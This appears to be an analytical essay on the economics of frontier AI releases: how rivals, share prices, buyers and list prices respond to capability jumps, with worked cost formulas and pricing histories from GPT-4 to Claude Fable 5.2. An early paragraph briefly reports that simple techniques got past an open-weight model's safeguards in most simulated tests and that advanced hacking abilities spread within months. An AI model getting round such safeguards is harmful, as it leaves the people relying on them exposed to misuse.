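The record since spring 2026 doesn't yet show leads getting longer. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) notes that ten weeks later Moonshot released a model that rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's on important benchmarks. Most of those benchmarks didn't test hacking, so this didn't prove Amodei wrong. But by September a group at Anthropic had concluded that models with hacking abilities like Mythos Preview's had arrived. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026),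 in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Anthropic has an interest in warning about open-weight rivals, but Epoch AI's scores also put GLM-5.3 within five points of Mythos Preview. An ability that Anthropic had thought too dangerous to sell openly could be downloaded within about five months.

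### What rivals do after a jump

A company's quickest response is to release a model it is already preparing. After R1 came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would bring forward some releases. OpenAI had already announced o3-mini in December, and released it 11 days after R1, with slightly higher scores. In late 2025 Altman declared a "code red" inside OpenAI soon after Google released Gemini 3 Pro, and GPT-5.2 took back the record within weeks. A company can't train a leading model from scratch in that time, so pressure from rivals mostly changes when customers get a model rather than how good it is.

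Rivals that can't match the leader can undercut it. When DeepSeek launched a very cheap model in May 2024, Alibaba cut the price of one of its models by 97%. DeepSeek's later R1 model also led some companies to give models away. Baidu, which had kept its models closed, released the weights of ERNIE 4.5 and cited DeepSeek as a reason. According to Mozilla, an open-weight model in August 2026 scored two points below Claude Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index and cost 30% as much. The head of the software company Kong told Axios that customers had turned to open-weight models because flagship models were too expensive.

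This leaves room for companies that never build the most capable models. Interconnects predicts that open-weight models will take a growing share of repetitive work, such as routine office processes, that businesses need done cheaply millions of times. Magic has specialised in coding and AI research. A jump in capability at a leading laboratory does such companies little harm unless the new model also does their particular task more cheaply or much better.

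Trying to return to the front is far more expensive. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was nearly 12 points behind the best model on Epoch AI's index. A year later, after a costly hiring spree, Meta's Muse Spark was still 6 points behind. Google, which had more to build on, went from 157 with Gemini 3.8 Flash in early September 2026, well below the leaders, to 166 with Gemini 4 Argon in October, level with Claude Fable 5.1.

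Companies without that kind of money may have to give up their independence. Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in 2023 to build a rival to ChatGPT. In March 2024, a year after GPT-4's release, Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff. GPT-4's long lead probably made Inflection's position harder, but the company had also failed to find a good source of income. SpaceX's purchase of xAI in February 2026 is poor evidence that falling behind forces companies to sell, because xAI had much stronger models than Inflection and already had the same controlling owner as SpaceX.

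### Share prices after AI releases

Share prices react within hours, long before contracts change, so they offer an early estimate of who might gain or lose from a release. A common method is to subtract the movement of the wider market:

unusual return = change in the company's share price − change in the market

This removes some of the general news, but not other news about the same company or industry.

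The largest reaction followed R1. On 27 January 2025 shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell 17%, cutting the company's value by about $590 billion. The Nasdaq Composite index fell about 3%, so Nvidia fell roughly 14 percentage points more than the index. Investors feared that cheaper training would reduce demand for chips. The shares rose about 9% the next day and were close to their old level by late February, before a wider fall in the market. They set a new record in June.

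DeepSeek had released R1 a week before the market fall and had published the low training cost of its base model in December, so the fall is hard to explain as simply a reaction to R1's capability. The weekend before the fall mainly brought publicity, as DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's download chart. R1 was also behind o1, so the biggest market reaction to any AI model followed a rival catching up cheaply, not a US laboratory jumping ahead.

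In early 2026 investors sold shares in companies whose products AI might replace. On 3 February, just after Anthropic released add-ons that let Claude do legal and other office work, shares in Thomson Reuters fell about 16% and those in RELX, which also sells legal information, fell about 14%. Software shares had already been falling in January, partly after disappointing company results, and they did not recover quickly as Nvidia's had. Later in February IBM's shares fell 13% in one day after Anthropic described how Claude could modernise old banking software. These losses followed new products rather than a new model, which suggests that investors were reacting to what customers could do with AI rather than to a test score.

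Mythos Preview is the closest test of a jump. On 27 March, after the leak, shares in several security companies, including CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, fell by around 6%. The wider US market also fell that day, so their fall relative to the market was smaller. It's also unclear whether the model was bad news for these companies. Palo Alto Networks became one of Anthropic's partners in April and used Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses, and customers who fear AI attacks may well spend more on security.

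During the much broader fall in AI shares in November 2026, investors were worried mainly about how companies were financing their AI spending, and also about the returns on it and possible data centre delays. That fall doesn't belong with these episodes, though it can easily look like a reaction to the strong new model it coincided with.

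## What a better model is worth to a buyer

Suppose a buyer gives a task to a model, has someone check the result, and has an employee do the task whenever the model fails. The expected cost per task is

c + k + (1 − p)H

where c is the charge for the model, k is the cost of checking, p is the chance that the model succeeds, and H is what the task costs when an employee does it.

In an invented example, H = $200 and k = $10. The old model succeeds half of the time and costs $2, so the task costs $2 + $10 + 0.5 × $200 = $112 on average. The new model succeeds 80% of the time and costs c, so the task costs c + $10 + 0.2 × $200 = c + $50 on average. The buyer saves money if c is below $62, which is 31 times the old model's price.

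An increase of that size would reset prices, but the calculation assumes that the old model is the buyer's only alternative. The table shows the results for other alternatives.

| Best alternative | Cost per task with the alternative | Most the buyer would pay for the new model |
|---|---|---|
| An employee and no AI | $200 | $150 |
| Old model, 50% success at $2 | $112 | $62 |
| Rival model, 75% success at $2 | $62 | $12 |
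| Rival model, 80% success at $5 | $55 | $5 |

The new model is equally good in every row. If checking costs the same for both models,

most the buyer would pay = rival's charge + (new success rate − rival's success rate) × H.

The price a seller can charge therefore depends on how much better its model is than the next-best one, not on capability itself. The same lead is worth more on expensive tasks. Ten extra percentage points of reliability are worth $20 on a $200 task and $500 on a $5,000 one.

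The two strongest public models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, are a current example. Astra matches Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and is three points behind on Artificial Analysis's index, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (2026). Fable 5.2's lead on Epoch AI's index ended within weeks, months earlier than the old trend suggested. The two models have the same list price, which fits the formula, though OpenAI may have copied Anthropic's price.

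A buyer needs to know a model's success rate on the buyer's own work, because success rates can differ greatly between jobs. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents at OpenAI succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). At the invented costs above, a check would cost $54 and a coding task $162. A model with a higher overall score may be worse for a particular user. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, judged Astra more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways, and mostly kept using Claude Opus 5.5.

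### Pricing models of different quality

Economists call products vertically differentiated when buyers agree on which one is better but differ in how much more they would pay for it. Buyers of AI models differ because a failure costs some of them much more than others.

Suppose buyers' values of H are spread evenly between $0 and $200, several rivals sell a model with 50% success at cost, and the leader's model succeeds 80% of the time and costs the same to run. A buyer chooses the leader's model if 0.3 × H is more than the premium, m, that the leader charges. The share of buyers who do so is 1 − m/60, so the leader's profit per potential buyer is

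m × (1 − m/60),

which is highest at m = $30, when half of them buy. If the rivals improve to 75%, no buyer would pay a premium above $10, and the best premium falls to $5. The leader has lost five-sixths of its profit although its own model is as good as before.

Prices also depend on the number of rivals. If only one company sold the 50% model and running costs were negligible, the same reasoning applied to both sellers gives prices of about $36 for the leader and $11 for the rival. Before the jump, when both sold equally good models, competition would have pushed both prices down to cost. A jump by one of two sellers can therefore raise the price of the older model too, because the leader's high price lets the rival charge more.

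A laboratory also competes with its own cheaper models. Suppose a laboratory without rivals sells to insurers, with H = $200, and marketing firms, with H = $40. Ignoring checking, insurers would pay up to $160 for a model with 80% success. The laboratory then offers marketing firms a small model with 60% success for $24. An insurer that bought the small model would be $96 better off than with no AI, so the laboratory can now charge insurers at most $64 for the large one. The laboratory therefore has a reason to delay the small model or limit what it can do. But a laboratory with strong rivals can't hold back its cheaper models for long, because customers would buy the rivals' models instead.

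### Shortages of computing capacity

A rival limits the leader's price only if it can serve the customers who would switch. Suppose a rival offers an equally good model at $5 but has enough chips for only a fifth of the market. The other buyers can only choose between the leader's model and the old one, so the most they would pay for the leader's model goes back up to $62. A shortage of chips can therefore keep prices high even after a rival has caught up, and new data centres would then bring them down.

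Particle News reports that demand for Claude had already strained Anthropic's computing supply by the time the company filed confidentially to sell shares. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* says a company in this position has to limit usage, delay new customers or buy scarcer and possibly more expensive capacity elsewhere. List prices don't directly reflect any of these measures, but the first two make the product worse for customers.

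A laboratory can also use its chips for its own research. In August, OpenAI put new security restrictions on its Astra model, and over the following week the number of chips running reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59.2%. Other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026). A laboratory that can use spare chips this quickly has little reason to sell capacity for less than it is worth to its own researchers.

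Too much capacity would have the opposite effect. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that its customers can leave at any time. If customers left and Anthropic still had to pay for the chips, it would gain from any sale priced above the small extra cost of serving the buyer. It might then cut prices even while it had the best model.

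### From test results to useful work

The formula leaves out several costs of switching models that tests don't measure. An organisation has to connect the new model to its software, check how it behaves, rewrite instructions and retrain staff. Suppose this costs $50,000 for an organisation with 1,000 tasks a month, and the work has to be repeated at the next switch. If a rival catches up after two months, the switch will have cost $25 for each task done in that time. That lowers the ceiling from $62 to $37 in one case, and makes switching pointless where the ceiling was $12. With a lead of a year, the cost would be about $4 a task.

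Checking may also become more expensive as models improve, because they produce longer and more difficult work. OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results on 6 October, then withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). OpenAI's researchers also complained about "AI slop" from agents. If checking cost $40 with the new model instead of $10, the most a buyer would pay for the model would fall by $30.

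A program written by an AI agent can pass every automated test and still need an hour's work before a company can use it, so the tests make the cost of that work easy to overlook. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports METR's finding that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when software scores it.

Liability for mistakes that nobody catches can outweigh all other costs. If the checker in the first example misses 5% of the model's failures, and each missed failure costs $10,000 in compensation or repairs, the average failure costs 0.95 × $200 + 0.05 × $10,000 = $690. A task then costs $357 with the old model, so the buyer is better off with a $200 employee, assuming the employee makes no such mistakes. With the new model a task costs c + $148, so the ceiling on c is $52. If a missed failure cost $50,000 instead, a model charging $2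 would need to succeed about 93% of the time to compete with the employee.

There is little public data on reliability that high. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls 50% success a low bar and objects that there are no results at 95% or 99%. METR, answering a similar question, says that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all very short, and that a few faulty ones could distort the result. It expects the trend at 99% to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, which are very similar to each other. Even if METR is right about the trend, buyers don't know how long a task today's models can complete with 99% reliability.

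Some work may also gain little from a jump. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, such as in choosing a new research direction (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). A strategy consultancy might therefore gain much less from a new model than a software company.

### Naam's comparison with internal data

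OpenAI has published some of the best data on how agents do in real work. Between March and October, the share of delegated research tasks that agents completed without anyone stepping in rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those that would take four to eight hours. The Rundown AI cautions that researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so better models may not account for the whole increase.

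Naam used these data, and similar data from Google, to compare task lengths inferred from index scores with the two companies' own figures at an 80% success rate. For matching models, the inferred lengths were 33 and 41 times the companies' figures. For the best models on 1 September, the inferred length was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about nine minutes. The gap grew between June and October.

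Twelve minutes is plausible even for agents that complete nearly half of all two-to-four-hour tasks. If we put OpenAI's two October success rates into METR's formula for time horizons, using the middle of each range, the 50% horizon is about 2.2 hours and the 80% horizon is about 16 minutes. The two horizons are far apart because success in OpenAI's data falls slowly as tasks get longer, so agents fail even short tasks fairly often.

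The gap is smaller at 50% success. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) puts the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) says the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or 40 hours. If that also refers to 50% success, it is about 18 times the 2.2 hours calculated from OpenAI's data.

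One objection Naam answers is that some of the tasks people give to agents are impossible. Those tasks would lower the success rate at every task length and make an 80% success rate especially hard to reach. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, agents would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Removing that 15% from the calculation raises the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to about 33, which closes only a small part of the gap.

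Another objection is that the index may be a poor basis for estimating time horizons. METR's own horizons are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a plausible systematic error in the human completion times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though the doubling time barely changed. An error that large could reduce Naam's ratio from 33 to 14.

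Anthropic's models are unlikely to be thirty times better at real work than the OpenAI and Google models in Naam's data, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models have similar scores on public tests. Anthropic reports that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. But that figure measures how much work Claude does, not how often it succeeds, so it can't show whether Claude is far ahead of the models in Naam's data.

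The way OpenAI collected its data may matter more. For its September report, OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether each task had succeeded, and grouped tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have taken. Errors in those estimates would mix short tasks with long ones, so success would appear to depend less on length than it does, and the calculated 80% horizon would be shorter. OpenAI also left out tasks with an uncertain outcome.

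Counting only unaided successes also understates what agents are worth. Over the six months before the September report, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. A researcher can save five hours by spending ten minutes correcting an agent, even if a test of unaided work would count the task as a failure. Naam's comparison is strong evidence that buyers shouldn't use a benchmark horizon as their value of p, but it doesn't show that agents save them only 12 minutes at a time.

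OpenAI's figures also allow a rough estimate of what a jump is worth. The success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks rose by 23 percentage points in seven months. At that rate, a model four months ahead of trend would have a success rate about 13 points higher, which is worth $26 on a task with H = $200. That is small compared with the cost of the task but 13 times the old model's $2 charge. Modest jumps can therefore justify very large price increases for some buyers, as long as no rival offers something similar.

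### Demand released at a threshold

A jump could have a much larger effect on tasks for which buyers don't yet use AI at all. A model is worth using only if it costs less on average than an employee doing the task, which requires

p > (c + k) ÷ H.

In the first example this threshold is 6%, so the buyer would already be using the old model. Now suppose a three-hour programming task costs $300 in an employee's time, using the model costs $20, and an hour of instructing and checking it costs $100. The model then has to succeed more than 40% of the time to be worth using. At OpenAI's success rates for tasks of this length, the company would have done the job without AI in March and with AI in October. Doubling the success rate would have moved the company from using the model for none of these tasks to using it for all of them.

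Spending inside OpenAI rose much faster than reliability. According to the investor Tunguz, the median researcher used $14 worth of AI a day in late March and more than $600 by mid-August. By October the median was $2,400, about 170 times the March figure, which would come to $552,000 a year over 230 working days. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have traded 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents.

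This is the best evidence that crossing a threshold can increase demand quickly, but it comes from unusual buyers. OpenAI values its researchers' usage at list prices, but the researchers don't pay for it from their own budgets. The survey question was hypothetical, and it asked about access to the best agents, not about how much better they were than a rival's. A bank paying $2,400 a day for each employee would examine the benefits much more closely.

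Even OpenAI's researchers needed time to change how they worked. At the start of 2026 the median researcher made only modest use of coding agents. The agents' total running time was less than the hours people worked until June, but about three times those hours by mid-August. These researchers had early access to the models, understood how the models worked and could ask the people who built them for help. Most organisations have none of these advantages, so their spending probably takes longer to respond to a better model.

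More use may not speed up the whole job much either. Google's model safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) finds that AI has automated parts of AI research but has not significantly sped up the process from end to end. If other buyers have the same experience, they will stop adding agents once the remaining human work becomes the bottleneck.

Anthropic's revenue is the clearest sign of fast adoption outside the laboratories. It reached $4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and the company projected $10.9 billion for the second, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Growth slowed in the third quarter, but that doesn't necessarily mean buyers had less use for better models. A shortage of chips could have held growth back, and Mowshowitz expects it to pick up again.

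Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* reports that the number of Anthropic's business customers spending more than $1 million a year rose from 500 in February to over 1,000 by early April. These customers were buying models close to the industry trend, since Mythos Preview was not on general sale.

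## What happened to prices after earlier advances

Laboratories have had several chances to charge a high price for a model that was ahead of its rivals. Whether prices rose or fell depends on the measure, because the list price of the best model, the price of a fixed level of capability and the cost per task can move in different directions.

Between OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5.2, the price per output token more than tripled, but the output cost of reaching the same score on a set of university-level maths problems fell by 63%. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) takes the example from a 2026 update by Epoch AI. In April 2025 o4-mini, set to high effort, solved about 27% of the problems using 43 million output tokens. In December GPT-5.2 reached the same score on its low setting with 5 million. A million output tokens cost $4.40 with o4-mini, according to ScriptByAI's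 price table, and $14 with GPT-5.2. Leaving out the input, the cost of running the whole set therefore fell from 43 × $4.40 = $189 to 5 × $14 = $70.

### The price of a fixed level of capability

Epoch AI's main estimate covers six benchmarks over three years. For each, the researchers used an earlier model's score as a threshold, such as GPT-3's score on the general-knowledge test MMLU. They recorded the price per million tokens of later models that reached it and fitted a trend to the logarithm of the price. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Across all thresholds, the annual decline ranged from ninefold to 900-fold.

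A price that falls ninefold a year halves about every 115 days, and one that falls 40-fold halves about every 69 days. Epoch AI was unsure whether the fastest falls would continue, because they came in the last year of the data.

These figures are prices per token, so they leave out how many tokens a model needs. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study by Erol and colleagues that instead measured the cost of a correct answer. That cost fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500, a set of competition problems, but only 3.23-fold on the harder AIME 2024. In the o4-mini example, which also takes the number of tokens into account, the cost fell about 4.4-fold a year. A buyer planning a budget would do better to assume a fall of three- to tenfold a year than one of 40-fold.

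Prices within a product tier fall much more slowly than this. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that token prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones, which is less than twofold a year in both cases. This is compatible with the faster decline because this year's economy model is much better than last year's. A firm that only needs its invoices sorted can move down a tier each year and get the full saving, while a firm that always buys the same tier gets most of the benefit as better work.

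### GPT-4

OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023 at $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, or 15 and 30 times the $2 it charged for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The claim predicts this kind of premium, and GPT-4 then remained the leading model for almost a year.

OpenAI cut its price by half or more within eight months of releasing GPT-4, while it still had a clear lead. It introduced GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023 at $10 and $30 per million input and output tokens. By August 2024 it was selling GPT-4o, a better model than the original GPT-4, at $2.50 and $10. *Higher Performance, Lower Prices* describes fierce competition among developers that year, with DeepSeek's V2 priced at $0.14 and $0.28. Competition probably explains the later cuts, but it is a weaker explanation for the first one. OpenAI may have found a cheaper way to run the model, or wanted to win customers before rivals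 caught up.

### o1 and o1-pro

OpenAI's o1, the clearest capability jump in the public record, cost $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens when it came out in December 2024, six times as much as GPT-4o. In March 2025 OpenAI added o1-pro, which used more computing power on each answer, at $150 and $600.

Both premiums disappeared quickly. OpenAI released o3, which scored higher than o1, in April 2025 at $10 and $40. In June it cut that price to $2 and $8 and, on the same day, released o3-pro at $20 and $80. In six months the price of OpenAI's reasoning models had fallen by 87%, to slightly less than the price of GPT-4o. For most of that time buyers also had an alternative, because since January DeepSeek had been selling R1, which was nearly as good as o1, for a small fraction of o1's price.

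The unit of pricing stayed the same after o1, but buyers now typically pay for more text because sellers bill a model's reasoning as output.

### GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5 is the most direct commercial test of a large pretraining run. OpenAI released it in February 2025 at $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, which were 30 and 15 times GPT-4o's prices. At launch, OpenAI warned that the model was very expensive to run and might not stay in the API. In April, it announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from the API in July, less than five months after launch. It pointed developers to GPT-4.1, which cost $2 and $8 and which OpenAI said performed as well or better on many tasks.

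GPT-4.5 was a real improvement, and its price could have made sense for a buyer whose tasks were expensive to get wrong. A task with 20,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens cost $1.80 with GPT-4.5 and 7 cents with GPT-4o. If each failure cost $200 of an employee's time, GPT-4.5 had to succeed only 0.9 percentage points more often to be worth the difference.

OpenAI already sold a better alternative to GPT-4.5 than GPT-4o. Its small reasoning model o3-mini scored higher than GPT-4.5 on Epoch AI's index and cost $1.10 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. Even if o3-mini had written ten times as many tokens as GPT-4.5, its output would have cost less than a third as much. Some buyers preferred GPT-4.5's prose or its broader knowledge, but there were evidently too few of them to justify the chips needed to run it.

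### Claude Opus

Anthropic charged $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens for its Opus models from early 2024 until November 2025, when it released Opus 4.5 at $5 and $25. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* notes that the new model outperformed its predecessor and generated fewer tokens, so the cost of a task fell by more than the two-thirds cut in list price.

This cut has lasted. Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and 5 all kept the same price, and Opus 5.5 now costs $4 and $20. It is the best example on record of a lasting price reset, but the reset was downwards, and no jump in capability at Anthropic caused it. Opus 4.5 came out within a week of Gemini 3 Pro, which had just taken the top score on Epoch AI's index. By then, OpenAI's best reasoning models also cost much less than the old Opus price, so Anthropic had good reason to cut it.

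Token prices have not changed since then, but the cost per task has sometimes risen. Opus 4.7 cost 30% to 40% more per task than Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2

Claude Mythos Preview is the best test of the claim because it combined a moderate jump in general capability, a larger jump in hacking, and a very high price. The last column of the table is based on the insurer's report from the opening example, with 200,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens.

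| Date in 2026 | Model | Input | Output | Multiple of the Opus price | Insurer's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | $25 | $125 | 5 | $7.50 |
| 9 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | $10 | $50 | 2 | $3.00 |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | $10 | $50 | 2 | $3.00 |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | $8 | $40 | 2 | $2.40 |

The price fell by 60% in the first nine weeks and by another 20% in November, for a total of 68% in seven months. The models improved with each release, so the price of Mythos Preview's level of capability fell by more than 68%.

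The table omits a cut Anthropic made in September, when it kept its headline prices but reduced the charge for cached input from $1 to $0.25 per million tokens. AI agents reread their earlier work at every step, so most of their input is cached. If an agent reads 1 million new tokens, rereads 50 million cached ones and writes 500,000, the job costs $85 with Fable 5 ($10 + $50 + $25), $47.50 with Fable 5.1 and $38 with Fable 5.2, ignoring the fee for storing text in the cache. For this buyer, the September release was a 44% price cut, much larger than November's.

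### Why the Mythos price fell

The June price cut looks most like the end of a preview rate that Anthropic never meant as a market price. In April, Anthropic was selling to a small group of selected partners. When it offered Fable 5 to everyone in June, it needed a price that many buyers would accept.

The price of Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, also supports this reading. Anthropic kept it restricted to vetted partners but gave it the same $10 and $50 price as Fable 5. If the April price had reflected what those partners would pay for exclusive hacking abilities, Anthropic could have gone on charging them more. Competition may have limited what they would pay, though, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had come close to Mythos Preview on hacking tests in late April.

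Lower running costs could also have contributed. *Behold Mythos!* notes that Anthropic did not disclose the new models' parameter counts or design. Fable 5 may therefore be smaller than Mythos Preview. A 60% fall in running costs in nine weeks would be unusually fast without a smaller model.

Competition is the best explanation for the November cut. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, had the same headline price as Fable 5.1. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*, describes a price war in which OpenAI's coding product, Codex, had been gaining on Anthropic's Claude Code because it was cheaper. Anthropic's revenue growth had slowed in the third quarter, and the company was preparing to go public. It set the new price at $8 and $40, exactly 20% below Astra's. Eight days later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra at the same price.

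*Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 also produces tokens up to 30% faster than its predecessor. If the same chips served 30% more tokens, each token would cost 23% less to produce, which is close to the size of the price cut. The speedup is only suggestive evidence of lower costs, because a company can also speed up a model by serving fewer customers at once on each chip. Lower costs may have made the cut affordable, but its timing and size suggest that it was a response to OpenAI.

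### What buyers did about the premium

Fable 5 cost twice as much per token as Opus 4.8, and most buyers apparently decided that it wasn't worth the extra money. In July, the 70,000 businesses that use Ramp's credit cards spent 8.0% of their money for Anthropic's models on Fable 5 and 28.0% on Opus 4.8, according to Ramp figures reproduced in Willison (2026). At those prices, they bought roughly seven times as many tokens from Opus 4.8. Fable 5 had been unavailable for part of June, which probably held it back, but companies also had reason to hesitate over the price. The Decoder reported that Fable 5 scored 5.7% higher than Opus 4.8 on Artificial Analysis's index, but that running all the tests cost $9,940 with Fable 5 and $4,970 with Opus 4.8.

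On 24 July, 45 days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic introduced Opus 5 at half the token price. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) put the average cost per task at $2.03 for Opus 5 and $2.75 for Fable 5, both at their highest settings, and Opus 5 scored a point higher. A buyer who had waited six weeks could have had the same general capability for 26% less per task. Anthropic had many reasons to protect its more expensive model, but its rivals were also selling strong models at Opus prices.

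### OpenAI's GPT-6 prices

OpenAI raised some prices and cut others in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra cost $10 and $50, which Yotta Labs calls double the previous flagship's list rate. CloudZero calls it 2.5 times the previous price, because GPT-5.6 Sol was then selling at a promotional $4 and $20. On 22 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol at $2 and $10 and the small GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50, half the price of the models they replaced. Astra then cost 100 times as much per token as Luna.

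A seller would price this way if failures cost some customers much more than others. The customers with the most to lose from failures pay more than before, and the rest pay less for a model that may well be better than last year's flagship. For comparison, GPT-5.3 costs $1.75 and $14 in OpenAI's enterprise price table.

OpenAI argues that the higher rate overstates the increase in cost, saying in its announcement that it trained Astra to finish tasks with fewer tokens and retries. Tests by Artificial Analysis partly support this. At maximum effort, Astra cost about 60% more per task than GPT-5.6 Sol. If that comparison used Sol's promotional price, Astra used about 36% fewer tokens, which offset only part of the 2.5-fold price difference. Astra compared much better with Fable 5.1. The two had equal scores and headline prices, but a task cost $3.26 with Astra and $7.63 with Fable 5.1. Two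 months before Anthropic cut its list price, its most capable public model therefore already cost more than twice as much per task as its closest rival.

### Lower token prices and higher bills

The cost per task of Anthropic's best model rose with both releases that made tokens cheaper. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 at maximum effort cost $3.76 per task, 20% more than Fable 5, because it wrote about 1.7 times as many tokens. Without the cut in the price of cached tokens, it would have cost about $5.16 per task.

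The increase was larger in November. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports an average cost of $26.54 per task. For the previous model, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* reports $4.47 per task at the lowest effort setting and up to 2.9 times as much at other settings, so the most expensive setting cost about $13. The cost per task at maximum effort therefore roughly doubled, while the token price fell by a fifth. The two figures come from slightly different versions of the index, which use the same nine tests.

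Costs per task are comparable only when they come from the same or nearly the same set of tests. At maximum effort, Fable 5.1 cost $3.76 per task on 1 September, $7.63 on a revised index eight days later, and about $13 on the version after that. The tasks had become longer and harder, while the model and its price had not changed.

The extra spending did bring better performance, with Fable 5.2 scoring 65 on the index at maximum effort, against 49 for Fable 5.1. But buyers can choose a lower setting, and often should. Anthropic's own results on FrontierCode 2.0 show how much the setting matters. This benchmark tests whether a change to a program is good enough to be accepted into a real project. The last column divides the cost by the success rate.

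| Model and effort | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per acceptable change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, high | $6.72 | About 45% | About $15 |
| Opus 5.5, max | $12.82 | 45.5% | $28 |
| Fable 5.2, max | $44.70 | Below 49.1% | Over $91 |

Fable 5.2 has twice the token price of Opus 5.5 but did equally good work for about half the cost. At maximum effort, Fable 5.2 cost nearly seven times as much as at high effort and scored lower than at the setting just below maximum. The choice of effort setting changed the buyer's bill far more than any of Anthropic's price cuts in 2026.

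This complicates the idea of a price reset, because list prices alone would not have shown changes in what buyers spent. A buyer whose bill doubles after a new release may be paying less for each unit of work but buying more of it. A seller can also raise its income per customer without changing its list prices, by releasing a model that thinks for longer by default.

### Whether any premium lasted

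The evidence is fairly clear in four of the five cases. GPT-4's premium shrank within eight months, o1's disappeared within six, and too few buyers were willing to pay GPT-4.5's. The Opus price cut lasted, but it followed competition rather than a jump in capability.

Mythos is harder to classify because most of its premium was gone by June, when its price fell from five times that of Opus to twice, but the remaining gap has held for six months and three generations. Before April 2026, the most capable Claude model on general sale cost $25 per million output tokens. The equivalent now costs $40, and the price of OpenAI's flagship has also risen to $40, from about $20 in the summer. Both laboratories have added a tier above their former best products, and so far customers have bought enough to sustain it.

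I would not call this a lasting reset upwards yet, for several reasons.

Even $50 is less than the $60 that OpenAI charged for GPT-4 and o1, or the $75 that Anthropic charged for Opus until late 2025, so top prices are back within their old range after an unusually cheap year. The higher price may reflect costs more than a lead in capability, since leaked documents described Mythos as larger than Opus, and a larger model takes more computing power to run.

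Buyers can also avoid the new tier easily. Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5, which costs half as much as Fable 5.2, for most everyday work. Google charges the same for Gemini 4 Carbon as Anthropic does for Opus 5.5, and Franzen puts Gemini 4 Carbon at 59 points on Artificial Analysis's index, six behind Fable 5.2.

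## How organisations buy AI, and what a jump would change

A laboratory can change its list prices in a day, but most large customers buy under contracts, budgets and approvals that change much more slowly. The terms of those contracts determine how soon a jump in capability would affect what organisations pay.

### Seats, tokens and commitments

Large organisations used to buy AI mainly by the seat, at a fixed fee for each employee. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* that private companies have rapidly moved from seats to consumption-based pricing, paying for the tokens they use, and that this model is now spreading to the US government.

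The change moves the risk of heavy use from the seller to the buyer. Suppose a firm pays $60,000 a month for 1,000 seats at $60 each. It then switches to paying by the token, and 50 heavy users each use $2,000 worth a month while the other 950 employees each use $10 worth. The monthly bill rises to $109,500, and the heavy users account for 91% of it. Tracy Woo of the research firm Forrester, whom Wilkinson quotes, warns that a small group of heavy users can turn successful adoption into a budgeting problem. Gartner, another research firm, says sellers are not open about how they count and bill tokens, which makes costs hard to predict.

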